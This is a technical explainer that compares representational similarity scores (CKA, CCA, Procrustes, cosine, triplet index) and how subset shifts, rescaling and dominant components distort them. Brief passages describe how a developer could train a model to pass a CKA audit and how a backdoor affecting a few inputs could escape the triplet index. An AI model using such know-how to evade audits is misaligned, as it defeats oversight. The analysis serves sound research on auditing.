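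To get the participation ratio, take the variances λ₁, λ₂, ... along the principal components and compute

```
PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)
```

The participation ratio is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1 if one component has all the variance. The diamond has variances of 2 and 0.5, which gives 6.25/4.25, or 1.47. On clean images, Lehmann and colleagues measured average participation ratios of about 13 for the satellite-image models and about 31 for the others.

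The limit exists because a very large shift swamps everything else in the moved copy. After centring, the copy consists of two distant groups, and its Gram matrix shows little more than which group each input belongs to. CKA then depends on how far the original Gram matrix already had the same two-group pattern. The proof makes this explicit with an equivalent formula, in which m₁ and m₂ are the average activations of the two groups in X:

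```
limit of CKA = r·(1-r) · ‖m₁ - m₂‖²/s · √PR
```

The limit is high if the two groups were already far apart and low if their centres were close together. It doesn't depend on the direction or length of the shift.

We can check this on the diamond by shifting (-2,0) and (0,-1). Half the inputs don't move, so r/(1-r) is 1. The unmoved points (2,0) and (0,1) average (1,0.5), so ‖m‖² is 1.25. The average squared length s is 2.5, and √PR is 1.21. The limit is therefore 1 × (1.25/2.5) × 1.21 ≈ 0.61. CKA falls toward this value as the shift grows, and is 0.86, 0.72 and 0.62 when the two points move left by 3, 10 and 100 units.

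The theorem also covers a single moved input, or outlier. Moving only (0,1) gives a CKA limit of 0.16. Moving only (2,0) gives 0.65, because that point was already further from the centre. Moving (2,0) and (-2,0) together gives 0, because the moved pair and the unmoved pair were both originally centred at the origin.

Davari and colleagues expect low limits in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty, keeps weights and therefore activations small. But weight decay makes ‖m‖² and s smaller together, so it need not change their ratio. The number of inputs is a better reason to expect low limits. By the formula, if we choose the moved inputs at random, the limit averages √PR/(n-1), however many move. This is 0.40 for the diamond, and below 0.001 for 10,000 inputs with a participation ratio of 31. A large enough shift of a random tenth of those 10,000 inputs, or of a single one,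 would therefore remove almost all the similarity that CKA measures.

Other scores respond differently to the same shifts. The table compares the original diamond with three copies, each with a shift of 10 units.

| Measure | All inputs moved right | (-2,0) and (0,-1) moved left | Only (0,1) moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Procrustes distance, centred and normalised (lower is closer) | 0 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
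| Raw cosine of matched inputs | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1 |

CCA changes very little because the moved inputs all shift in the same direction. Any weighted sum of columns that does not use that direction stays the same, so at most one canonical correlation can fall below 1. SVCCA is less robust, because a large enough shift can account for 99% of the variance, and SVCCA then discards every other direction. The raw cosine is unaffected by the last shift, because (0,1) and (0,11) point the same way.

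Shifting the same subset of inputs in both representations has the opposite effect on CKA. If (2,0) and (0,1) move right by 10 units in the original, and the corresponding points move the same way in the swapped copy, CKA between the two rises from 0.87 to above 0.999. The vertical coordinates are as unrelated as before, but they now make up a tiny part of the variance.

### Whether the drop is a mistake

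Davari and colleagues consider the low scores misleading because the shift may not affect a later layer. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations. If its weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, the shift doesn't change the sum. In the last column of the table, for example, a neuron that uses only the horizontal coordinate outputs 2, -2, 0 and 0 both before and after the shift, even though CKA is 0.26.

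They extend this result to classification. Suppose a flat boundary separates the inputs that move from those that don't. Moving the first group parallel to the boundary leaves every point at the same distance from it, so the same linear classifier works equally well before and after the move. CKA still falls to the same limit as in the earlier result.

This argument depends on the later layers not using the direction of the shift. If they do use it, the network's computation has changed on only some inputs, and a bias cannot cancel the difference because it adds the same amount to every input. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to recognise harmful requests could produce this kind of shift, and an auditor would then want the score to fall. CKA falls by the same amount whether or not later layers use the direction, because its formula does not take those layers into account.

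A subset shift is also less clearly harmless in a transformer. A long shift in a direction that no neuron uses still makes the moved activations longer, so the normalisation step shrinks all their other coordinates, including the ones that later neurons use.

### Cubes and photographs

Davari and colleagues first tested linear CKA on artificial data. They drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from a similar cube centred 1.1 units away along the first axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. CKA between the original and moved versions quickly dropped below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this set-up.

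They present the result as counterintuitive, since the points within each cube keep their relative positions and the cubes remain separate. But before the shift, the cubes are barely separated by distance. Two random points are typically 12.91 units apart if they come from the same cube and 12.96 if they come from different cubes. Moving one cube far away therefore greatly increases about half of all pairwise distances. A researcher who wants a score to reflect distances should expect it to fall here. The example does show that CKA can be low when a linear classifier still separates the two groups.

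RBF CKA also dropped below 0.2 when the bandwidth σ was the median distance between inputs or half of it. The shift had no effect when σ was 0.2 times the median, but Davari and colleagues warn that such a narrow bandwidth captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

In the cube test, the relationships were probably trivial. With that bandwidth, the RBF kernel gives two points a median distance apart a closeness of exp(-12.5), or about 0.000004. Nearly all distances within the original cubes are close to the median, so each point is close to itself and practically nothing else. If the bandwidth stays that narrow after the shift, the second table looks the same. Two unrelated sets of widely spaced points would also produce matching tables.

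Distances between real activations vary more, so a narrow bandwidth can be informative. Gröger and colleagues describe it as emphasising local structure over global geometry. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used σ = 0.2 for this purpose when comparing image models. The scores varied slightly more with the choice of images than linear CKA scores did, even with 30,000 images per sample instead of 10,000. Researchers who use a narrow bandwidth to avoid the effect of subset shifts are therefore measuring local structure more than global geometry, and they need more data.

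In the second experiment, Davari and colleagues took a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images. A linear classifier fitted to these activations was about 91% accurate. They then moved the activations for all the images of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA fell quickly towards 0, although the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both the original and the moved activations.

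Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther. The experimenters added all these shifts by hand, so the results show how CKA responds to them but not how often training produces them.

### Networks with a chosen CKA map

Researchers often summarise a network with a CKA map, a grid of the CKA scores between every pair of its layers. In most published maps, neighbouring layers have high scores and distant layers have lower ones. Davari and colleagues tested whether they could change a trained network's map without changing what the network does.

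They retrained the network to reproduce the original network's outputs and to match a target map. During training, they reduced the weight on matching the map whenever the network's accuracy was more than a set threshold below the original's, and increased the weight otherwise.

| Network and score | Original accuracy | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
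|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Image classifier, RBF CKA (σ = 0.8 of the median) | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

The first classifier could also display maps shaped like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, or a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The maps resembled their targets closely but not perfectly, because the procedure prioritized accuracy.

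Making layers similar reduced accuracy by almost nothing, while making them all dissimilar reduced it more in some settings. The vision transformer lost 3.5 percentage points, and the image classifier lost 4.2 with RBF CKA and σ at 0.4 of the median distance. Accuracy on the original test set is a narrow measure of what a network does, so Davari and colleagues also tested the retrained classifiers on photographs with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. Average accuracy was 66.0% for the original classifier and between 65.5% and 66.0% for the three retrained ones.

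The CKA maps of wide networks often show a large block of similar layers, and researchers had drawn conclusions about wide networks from it. Later work traced the block to a few dominant datapoints. In another test, Davari and colleagues retrained three wide networks to produce the CKA map of a narrow one. The block disappeared, and accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% in the first network, from 93.7% to 94.1% in the second, and from 93.7% to 93.2% in the third. The networks worked about as well without the block, so the block alone is poor evidence about how wide networks solve their task.

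Davari and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the version whose layers were all similar, and found that part of one class had moved away from everything else in a single direction. The retraining had produced a subset shift even though nothing in it specified how the activations should change, but this happened only under pressure to alter the score.

That pressure limits how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues write that they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that many applications may never encounter the shifts they describe. They urge most caution when researchers do not know or control how a model was trained, as with downloadable pretrained models. Auditors face a more specific danger, because a developer who knows they will check CKA can train a model to pass with little loss of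 accuracy.

### Later tests

Later work has repeated the criticism and extended it to other measures. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites subset shifts and targeted manipulation as known weaknesses of CKA, but proposes a correction for a separate problem, the inflated scores CKA gives when there are few inputs and many dimensions. That correction does not prevent manipulation, since Davari and colleagues had already used an unbiased estimator for their maps.

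Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, based a test on the outlier result. They moved 2% of the points in two datasets, one of 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and the other of 10,000 activations from a vision transformer. Each of these points moved in a random direction, by a multiple of the average distance between points. As that multiple grew, CKA fell to near zero, even though 98% of the points had not moved. SVCCA and PWCCA fell less.

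Nearest-neighbour overlap also fell to near zero, which is surprising because the score depends only on which points are near each other. Soares and colleagues traced this to their use of dot products to define closeness. A very long vector has large dot products with many others, so one outlier can appear in neighbour lists across the dataset. Using Euclidean distance should prevent most of the drop. Distant outliers would drop out of other points' lists, and if the 2% are a random selection, the unmoved points would lose only about 2% of their neighbours on average. The overlap would then stay at about 0.96 or higher.

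Neighbour overlap can also miss a large subset shift. Soares and colleagues describe three tight clusters, with the third much closer to the first than to the second. If the whole third cluster moves close to the second, each point keeps the same k nearest neighbours as long as k is smaller than the cluster size, so the overlap is 1. Linear CKA would be about 0.25 if the first two clusters are much farther from each other than the third is from whichever one it is near.

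Soares and colleagues propose the triplet similarity index as an alternative. The index is the share of all statements of the form "A is closer to B than to C" on which two representations agree. Moving 2% of the inputs can affect only triplets that contain a moved input. About 94% of triplets (0.98 cubed) contain none, so the index stays at 0.94 or higher however far the outliers move. It also detects the moved cluster, because the third cluster is no longer closer to the first than to the second.

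Robustness to outliers is useful when the outliers are corrupted data, but not when they are what the auditor is looking for. Suppose fine-tuning installs a backdoor that changes the activations on 2% of the test prompts. The triplet index cannot fall below 0.94, so the backdoor could pass for a minor change. CKA could fall nearly to zero, but a single odd prompt could cause the same drop.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, and suggest orthogonal Procrustes distance as one with a clear meaning. In the toy data, though, Procrustes distance changes strongly under the same subset shifts as CKA, so a few moved inputs could still be the cause even when the two agree. For a model and its fine-tuned copy, whose coordinates usually still correspond, we can check more directly by listing how far each input moved, removing the few that moved furthest, and computing the score again.

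## Rescaling: CCA and cosine similarity

Stretching one axis of a representation doesn't change CCA, but it can cut linear CKA by more than half and raise the cosine similarity between the representations of two inputs from 0 to nearly 1. Whether a stretch is a real difference between two models depends on which activations we compare and on what, if anything, set the scale of each axis.

### One stretch, three scores

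If we multiply the diamond's vertical coordinate by 4, the inputs move to (2,0), (-2,0), (0,4) and (0,-4), and the diamond becomes twice as tall as it is wide. Mean CCA between the two versions is 1, and linear CKA is 8/17, or 0.47. The similarity form of Procrustes distance, which divides the sum of the singular values of XᵀY by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖, is 0.80.

Both versions have the same two principal components. One separates the first two inputs and the other separates the last two. Only the sizes of the components differ. The squared coordinates along them add up to 8 and 2 in the original, and to 8 and 32 in the stretched copy. When the components match like this, each score is the cosine between two lists of sizes.

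| Score | Original | Stretched | Cosine between the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | √8, √2 | √8, √32 | 0.80 |
| Linear CKA | 8, 2 | 8, 32 | 0.47 |

CCA first rescales every component to the same size, which removes the stretch. Procrustes similarity uses the components' lengths, while CKA uses the squares of those lengths, so large components count for much more in CKA. If we keep stretching the vertical axis, Procrustes similarity falls towards 0.45 and CKA towards 0.24. The diamond gets these same scores against a representation with no horizontal coordinate, so CKA can't distinguish an extreme stretch from the loss of a coordinate.

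The components of two real representations rarely match one to one. Kornblith and colleagues show that mean squared CCA and linear CKA both sum the squared overlaps between each component of X and each component of Y. CCA weights all the overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances.

### Wide layers

If a similarity score is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it is the same for all full-rank representations in layers with at least as many neurons as examples. The earlier proof covered square matrices, and it needs one more step for layers with more neurons than examples.

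Let X and Y be matrices with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n, and let the rows of each be linearly independent. We can add p - n rows to X to make a square, invertible matrix X⁺, and do the same for Y to get Y⁺. The map A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is invertible, and X⁺A = Y⁺. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. A score that doesn't change under invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same value against any third representation.

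Centring makes the problem slightly worse, because n centred inputs span at most n - 1 dimensions. Three inputs in two dimensions form a triangle, and a linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other. CCA is therefore 1 for every pair of two-dimensional representations of three inputs, unless the points of one lie on a line. CCA would give 449 perfect correlations between the Llama matrix (450 prompts by 4,096 columns) and a random matrix of the same size.

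Collecting more inputs solves this, though chance can still inflate the scores when inputs only slightly outnumber dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some image networks have layers with more dimensions than their training set has examples, so comparing those layers would require more examples than training the networks did.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) applies the theorem to claims that models converge. If "the same representation" means the same up to an invertible linear map, wide models converge almost automatically on a small sample. If it means the same distances, models with different widths and training objectives generally cannot converge. Published tests mostly use scores that ignore rotations and isotropic scaling, a standard between these two. Yao and colleagues argue that a convergence claim has no definite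 truth value until researchers say which transformations they ignore.

### What a model's outputs determine

With enough inputs, there is a good reason to ignore linear maps, at least in a language model's last layer. The model turns the text so far, x, into a final vector f(x), called the embedding of the context. It also has a vector g(y) for every word-piece y in its vocabulary, called an unembedding. The probability that y comes next depends on their dot product:

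```
P(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))
```

If we multiply the second coordinate of every f(x) by 4 and divide the second coordinate of every g(y) by 4, no dot product f(x) · g(y) changes. For example, (0,1) · (3,8) and (0,4) · (3,2) are both 8. The diamond and its stretched copy could therefore be the last layers of two models that give identical probabilities for every word, even though CKA between them is 0.47. More generally, we can multiply every f(x) by any invertible matrix without changing the dot products, as long as we multiply every g(y) by the inverse of that matrix's transpose.

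The converse also holds under certain conditions, by a theorem that *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates from earlier work. Suppose two models have last layers of the same width m and give the same probabilities on all inputs. Suppose also that, in one of them, the vectors f(x) span all m dimensions, and so do the differences between unembeddings. Then an invertible linear map turns one model's last layer into the other's. The condition on unembeddings requires more word-pieces than dimensions, which is easy to meet in language models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, has 32,000 word-pieces and 4,096 dimensions.

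The proof is short. Choose a reference word-piece y₀. Equal probabilities imply equal log-ratios, so f(x) · (g(y) - g(y₀)) is the same number in both models. Choose m word-pieces whose differences from y₀ are independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L' for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L'ᵀf'(x) for every input, and because L is invertible,

```
f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L'ᵀ f'(x)
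```

The matrix in front of f'(x) is the same for every input. It must be invertible because the vectors f(x) span all m dimensions.

This argument for CCA is strong, but it covers only the last representation before the probabilities, although the two networks may differ in depth and design. A CCA of 1 also doesn't guarantee equal outputs. If we double every f(x) and leave the unembeddings alone, CCA between the original and changed models is 1 for both the f(x) and the unembeddings, but the changed model is more confident in its predictions.

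### Outputs that are close but not equal

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so Nielsen and colleagues ask what follows if the probabilities are only close. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations. Some of the same researchers had earlier constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence is as small as one likes, but whose representations no invertible linear map can bring close together. The KL divergence can miss differences in outputs to which both models give almost no probability.

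The logit distance avoids this. Logits are the dot products f(x) · g(y), which Nielsen and colleagues centre so that they average zero for each input. The logit distance d is the square root of the average, over inputs, of the squared distance between two models' lists of logits. It counts unlikely outputs as much as likely ones. They prove that

```
mean CCA ≥ 1 - d² / (m · μ)
```

Here m is the width and μ is the smallest variance of one model's logits along their first m principal components. If m is 50, d² is 1 and μ is 0.1, mean CCA must be at least 0.8. If just one of those variances drops to 0.01, μ is 0.01 and the bound is -1, which guarantees nothing.

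A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability falls below some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 100 classes, τ can't exceed 0.01, so the multiplier is at least about 8,500. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that minimum is nearly 14 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the limit is too loose to help in practice.

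They tested this with distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On a small synthetic task, students trained on KL divergence and students trained on squared logit distance both reached 99.9% accuracy, but mean CCA with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the KL students had 48.0% accuracy and a mean CCA of 0.52, while the logit students had 49.3% accuracy and a mean CCA of 0.76. The third dataset had pictures of birds labelled with 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Linear probes on the KL students identified these attributes only slightly better than chance, even though the KL students classified the birds more accurately than the logit students did.

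On the synthetic and bird datasets, the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well each kind of training worked rather than from what KL divergence overlooks. The accuracy figures still show that two models can label a test set equally well while their last layers are far from linearly equivalent.

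### Hidden layers, and low CKA between equivalent networks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to earlier layers. It considers networks that solve a hard task with no redundant neurons. It proves that if a linear map relates two such networks at the last layer, they also match neuron by neuron at every earlier layer compared, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. In ReLU networks, each pair of matched neurons can differ by its own scale factor. The proof uses the kink in the ReLU function at zero. A neuron that affects the output leaves a kink in the next layer, and a linear map can't move or remove it.

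This does not guarantee a high CKA. Two networks can contain the same neurons at different scales, or different numbers of copies of each. Suppose a network has 16 copies of the diamond's vertical neuron. Its Gram matrix is then identical to that of the diamond stretched by 4, so CKA with the original is again 0.47. The next layer can compute exactly what it did before by giving each copy a sixteenth of the original weight. Yamins and Nayebi prove that such differences can dominate raw RSA and CKA scores, so networks that compute the same function can look arbitrarily different. They propose removing the redundant part before comparing.

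A near-perfect linear CKA provably guarantees that two representations closely match after rotation and rescaling. High values are therefore more informative than low ones, although the representations could still differ in a direction with very little variance.

The theorems assume that networks have no redundancy and that training does not steer weights into the exceptional set. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing both assumptions to future work. In transformers, the neuron-by-neuron result holds inside the feed-forward layers and a related result holds for attention, but only the linear match holds in the residual stream.

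None of this refutes Kornblith and colleagues' case for counting stretches as differences. The function a network computes doesn't determine the scale of each axis, but training may still produce the same scale every time, and their results on ten image classifiers suggest that it often does. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model, but say researchers must show it is stable across random initializations before attributing it to anything more general.

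### Cosine similarity depends on the axes

Cosine similarity ignores the length of each activation, but not the scale of each axis.

The vectors (1,1) and (1,-1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we stretch the first axis by 10, they become (10,1) and (10,-1), and the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. If we stretch the second axis by 10 instead, it is about -0.98. Stretching the first axis by t gives a cosine of (t² - 1)/(t² + 1), so we can get any value between -1 and 1 by choosing t. Centring removes the effect of a common shift on cosines, but not the effect of stretching an axis.

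In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus show that some training methods leave the stretch of each coordinate arbitrary. They study recommender systems that learn a vector for every user and every item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. Suppose a user has the vector (3,2), and two items have the vectors (1,1) and (1,-1). The predicted scores are 5 and 1. If we multiply the items' first coordinate by 10 and divide the user's by 10, the scores stay the same, but the cosine between the items rises from 0 to 0.98.

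Whether training rules this out depends on its penalty term. Steck and colleagues compare two common ones. The first penalises large values in the product of the two learned matrices, which a stretch doesn't change, so every stretch is an equally good solution. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. The second penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, as weight decay does. In the example, the stretch raises the sum of squared coordinates from 17 to 206, which would increase this penalty. With the second penalty, the solution is unique apart from rotations, and its cosines are well defined. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

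The researchers also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and learned vectors with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable choices of stretch gave very different cosine similarities between items. The researchers did not test deep networks, but they expect similar or worse problems there because different layers may have different penalties.

Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. Bouhsine argues that forcing every item vector to have length 1 during training rules out a stretch, because a stretch would change the lengths. Dividing each vector by its length after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed the angles.

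Bouhsine's proof has a gap. The items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71) both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0. Multiplying the first coordinates by √0.5 and the second by √1.5 gives (0.50, 0.87) and (0.50, -0.87), which also have length 1, but the cosine is now -0.5. The conclusion does hold when a dataset has enough varied items, as real datasets usually do, because no stretch can then preserve all their lengths.

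The defence applies to models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions and normalises its output vectors during training, but not to hidden activations in general. Bouhsine lists deep networks among the problem cases because weight decay and other parts of training each favour some scaling of the axes that nobody chose.

### An inner product for language models

If ordinary dot products depend on arbitrary axes, we could look for a better way to measure angles. Park, Choe and Veitch propose one for unembeddings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They represent a concept as a direction, such as the average difference between the vectors in pairs like "queen" and "king" or "actress" and "actor". Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary freely without the other. For example, a word's language can change without changing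 the gender of the person it describes. Park and colleagues call an inner product (a generalised dot product) causal if it puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

To find one, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any causally separable concept. This leads to the formula

```
⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v
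```

where C is the covariance matrix of all the unembeddings. The calculation is equivalent to whitening the vocabulary and then taking ordinary dot products.

This inner product solves the problem of arbitrary axes. Suppose the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction, and we stretch the first axis by 10. C now has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the vectors (1,1) and (1,-1) become (10,1) and (10,-1). Their inner product is 100/100 - 1, or 0, as it was before the stretch. The same cancellation works for any invertible linear map, so cosines computed with this inner product stay the same under such maps, as CCA does, while ordinary cosines and CKA can change.

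Requiring right angles still leaves one free number per dimension in the formula. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 because they have no principle for choosing other values.

They tested 27 concepts in Llama 2. Under the causal inner product, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, except for related concepts, such as different verb forms. The ordinary dot product also worked reasonably well in Llama 2, with some exceptions. For example, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with those of many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product captured the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not.

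Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening creates right angles by itself. If a model had at least as many dimensions as word-pieces, whitening could put all the unembeddings at right angles to one another, whatever the model had learned. This is the same problem as with wide layers. Real models have fewer dimensions than word-pieces, but random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are still nearly at right angles, with cosines of about 0.02 in size.

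Golechha and colleagues mainly challenge a follow-up paper by Park's group about hierarchies, which predicts, for example, that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". They found much the same pattern with nonsense categories and with random, untrained unembeddings. They also reported that joy and sadness, which are opposites, appeared to be at right angles.

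One of the follow-up's authors replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. When one was used, the cosine between the two emotions was 0.22. The author agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. Shuffling the unembeddings among words preserved the right angles, because the words for "mammal" are also among the words for "animal". When the researchers estimated the two vectors from separate parts of the data, only the unshuffled version kept its right angles. This is reasonable evidence that the hierarchy result is not only an artefact of whitening.

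The predicted cosine of 0 between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors may not hold beyond unembeddings. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the follow-up's method to whitened activations from texts about mathematics, in two language models. Over 120 pairs, the cosine averaged about -0.67, compared with -0.70 when the "parent" was an unrelated concept.

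Other tests of whitening also disagree. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on unembeddings learned meaningful features only after whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whitening as a step in transferring concept directions between languages and found no benefit on its measure across 17 models. For comparing models, the causal inner product at least gives values that don't depend on arbitrary axes. But a value near 0 is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate, since unrelated directions nearly always have values near 0. Overlaps between related concepts are more informative.

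### Cosines between separately trained models

If we instead take the cosine between an input's activations in two separately trained models, even a rotation changes the result. Turning the diamond by 90 degrees gives every input a cosine of 0 with its original position, and turning it by 180 degrees gives every input a cosine of -1, although the diamond's shape stays the same.

The residual streams of separately trained models can differ by what looks like a random rotation, as McCann found in small models. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation gives cosines that average 0 and typically differ from it by about 0.016. Two unrelated models would give the same result, so you can't use a raw cosine near 0 to distinguish a rotated copy from an unrelated model. Without centring, the cosine may be far from 0, but it could simply be the cosine between the two models' average activations.

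Fitting a rotation first makes the comparison meaningful. It is safest to fit the rotation on one set of inputs and compute the cosines on another. The second set is essential if we fit a flexible linear map instead, because on a wide layer such a map can fit the first set perfectly even when the models are unrelated. Yao and colleagues warn of a similar mistake within a single model, when researchers reuse a direction from one layer in another just because both layers have the same number of dimensions.

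### What normalisation layers leave free

A transformer's normalisation steps determine which rescalings its later layers can undo. Llama models divide each input's activations by their root mean square, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. (The standard version also subtracts the average coordinate.)

Multiplying all of one input's activations by 10 barely changes the output of this step. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so in that respect it matches what the next layer receives. But length still matters in the residual stream, because later layers add to it. Adding (0,2) turns (2,0) by 45 degrees but turns (20,0) by only about 6.

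Stretching a single axis before normalisation changes each input's length by a different factor. For example, if we divide the inputs (1,1) and (0,1) by their lengths, their vertical coordinates become 0.71 and 1. If we first stretch the horizontal axis by 10, they become 0.10 and 1. No fixed later weight can undo this, because it would have to multiply the first coordinate by about 7 and leave the second unchanged. In the residual stream, a rotation can be just a change of coordinates, but an uneven stretch generally can't. This supports using CKA or Procrustes distance there.

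After the gains, activations can again be stretched along a coordinate without changing the output, because doubling one gain can be offset by halving the next layer's weights on that coordinate. Four points of length 1 on the axes become the diamond if the gains are 2 and 1, and the stretched copy if they are 2 and 4. Recording the activations just before the gains would avoid the problem. Every input's activation vector has the same length at that point, so if two models of equal width always gave the same probabilities, the linear map between their final layers would have to preserve that length for every input. With enough varied inputs, only a rotation or reflection can do that, and linear CKA would then be 1.

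Attention layers allow even more freedom. They use dot products to compare a query vector from one position in the text with key vectors from other positions. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged but alters the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines. It could discard the keys for different words in two models that compute the same function. They accept that the method works but dispute that cosines between keys can explain what the model computes. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which restricts which matrices preserve the dot products but still allows some stretching.

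## Dominant dimensions and dominant inputs

Linear CKA can be close to 1 for two representations that agree on only one principal component, if that component carries most of the variance. Many networks have such a component, because a few dimensions take very large values or a few inputs produce very large activations.

### CKA as a weighted form of CCA

To derive the variance weights that separate linear CKA from mean squared CCA, take a centred representation X. Its i-th principal component gives every input a coordinate. List these coordinates, scale the list to length 1, and call it uᵢ. Let λᵢ be the sum of the squared coordinates before scaling, which is proportional to the component's variance. The Gram matrix of X is then a sum with one term per component:

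```
K = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + ...
```

For Y, call the lists wⱼ, the sizes μⱼ and the Gram matrix L. Each pair of components, one from X and one from Y, adds λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² to the numerator of CKA. The norm of K is the square root of λ₁² + λ₂² + ..., because the lists uᵢ are at right angles to one another. Together these give the form that Kornblith and colleagues used to relate the two scores:

```
CKA              = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)
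mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / p
```

If λ₁ and μ₁ are far larger than the other sizes, every other term is negligible. CKA is then (u₁·w₁)², the squared cosine between the two leading components.

Suppose two representations share one component of variance 100, and each also has ten components of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other representation. Only the shared component adds to the numerator of CKA, which is 100 · 100, or 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 10 · 1², or 10,010, so CKA is 0.999. Procrustes similarity uses the variances without squaring them and is 100/110, or 0.91. Mean squared CCA is 0.09 because only one of the eleven components matches.

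The scores change places if the large component is unrelated and the ten small ones match.

| Measure | Large component shared, ten small ones unrelated | Large component unrelated, ten small ones shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |

A dominant component can therefore hide agreement as well as disagreement, even if its variance is less than 100. If the shared component had a variance of 9.5, it would hold slightly less than half of the total variance, and CKA would still be 0.90.

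*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that when a representation is compared with a copy in which one component has changed, the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance, while the effect on Procrustes similarity grows with the variance itself. In the example, replacing one small component with an unrelated one lowers CKA by 0.0001 and Procrustes similarity by 0.009.

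### Deleting components from BERT

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) checked whether small components hold anything useful, since these components would not matter much if they held only noise. They argue that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes.

Ding and colleagues studied 210 versions of BERT, an early transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and 100 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Ten of the BERT models differed in the random seed of their original training. Another 100 shared their original training and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. The last 100 were smaller and covered every pairing of ten original training seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. Ding and colleagues centred each representation and divided it by its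 norm before making comparisons.

For the deletion test, they took the last layer of a BERT model, which has 768 dimensions, and removed its principal components, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the reduced layer was further from the original than the last layer of a BERT model trained from another seed was.

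| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
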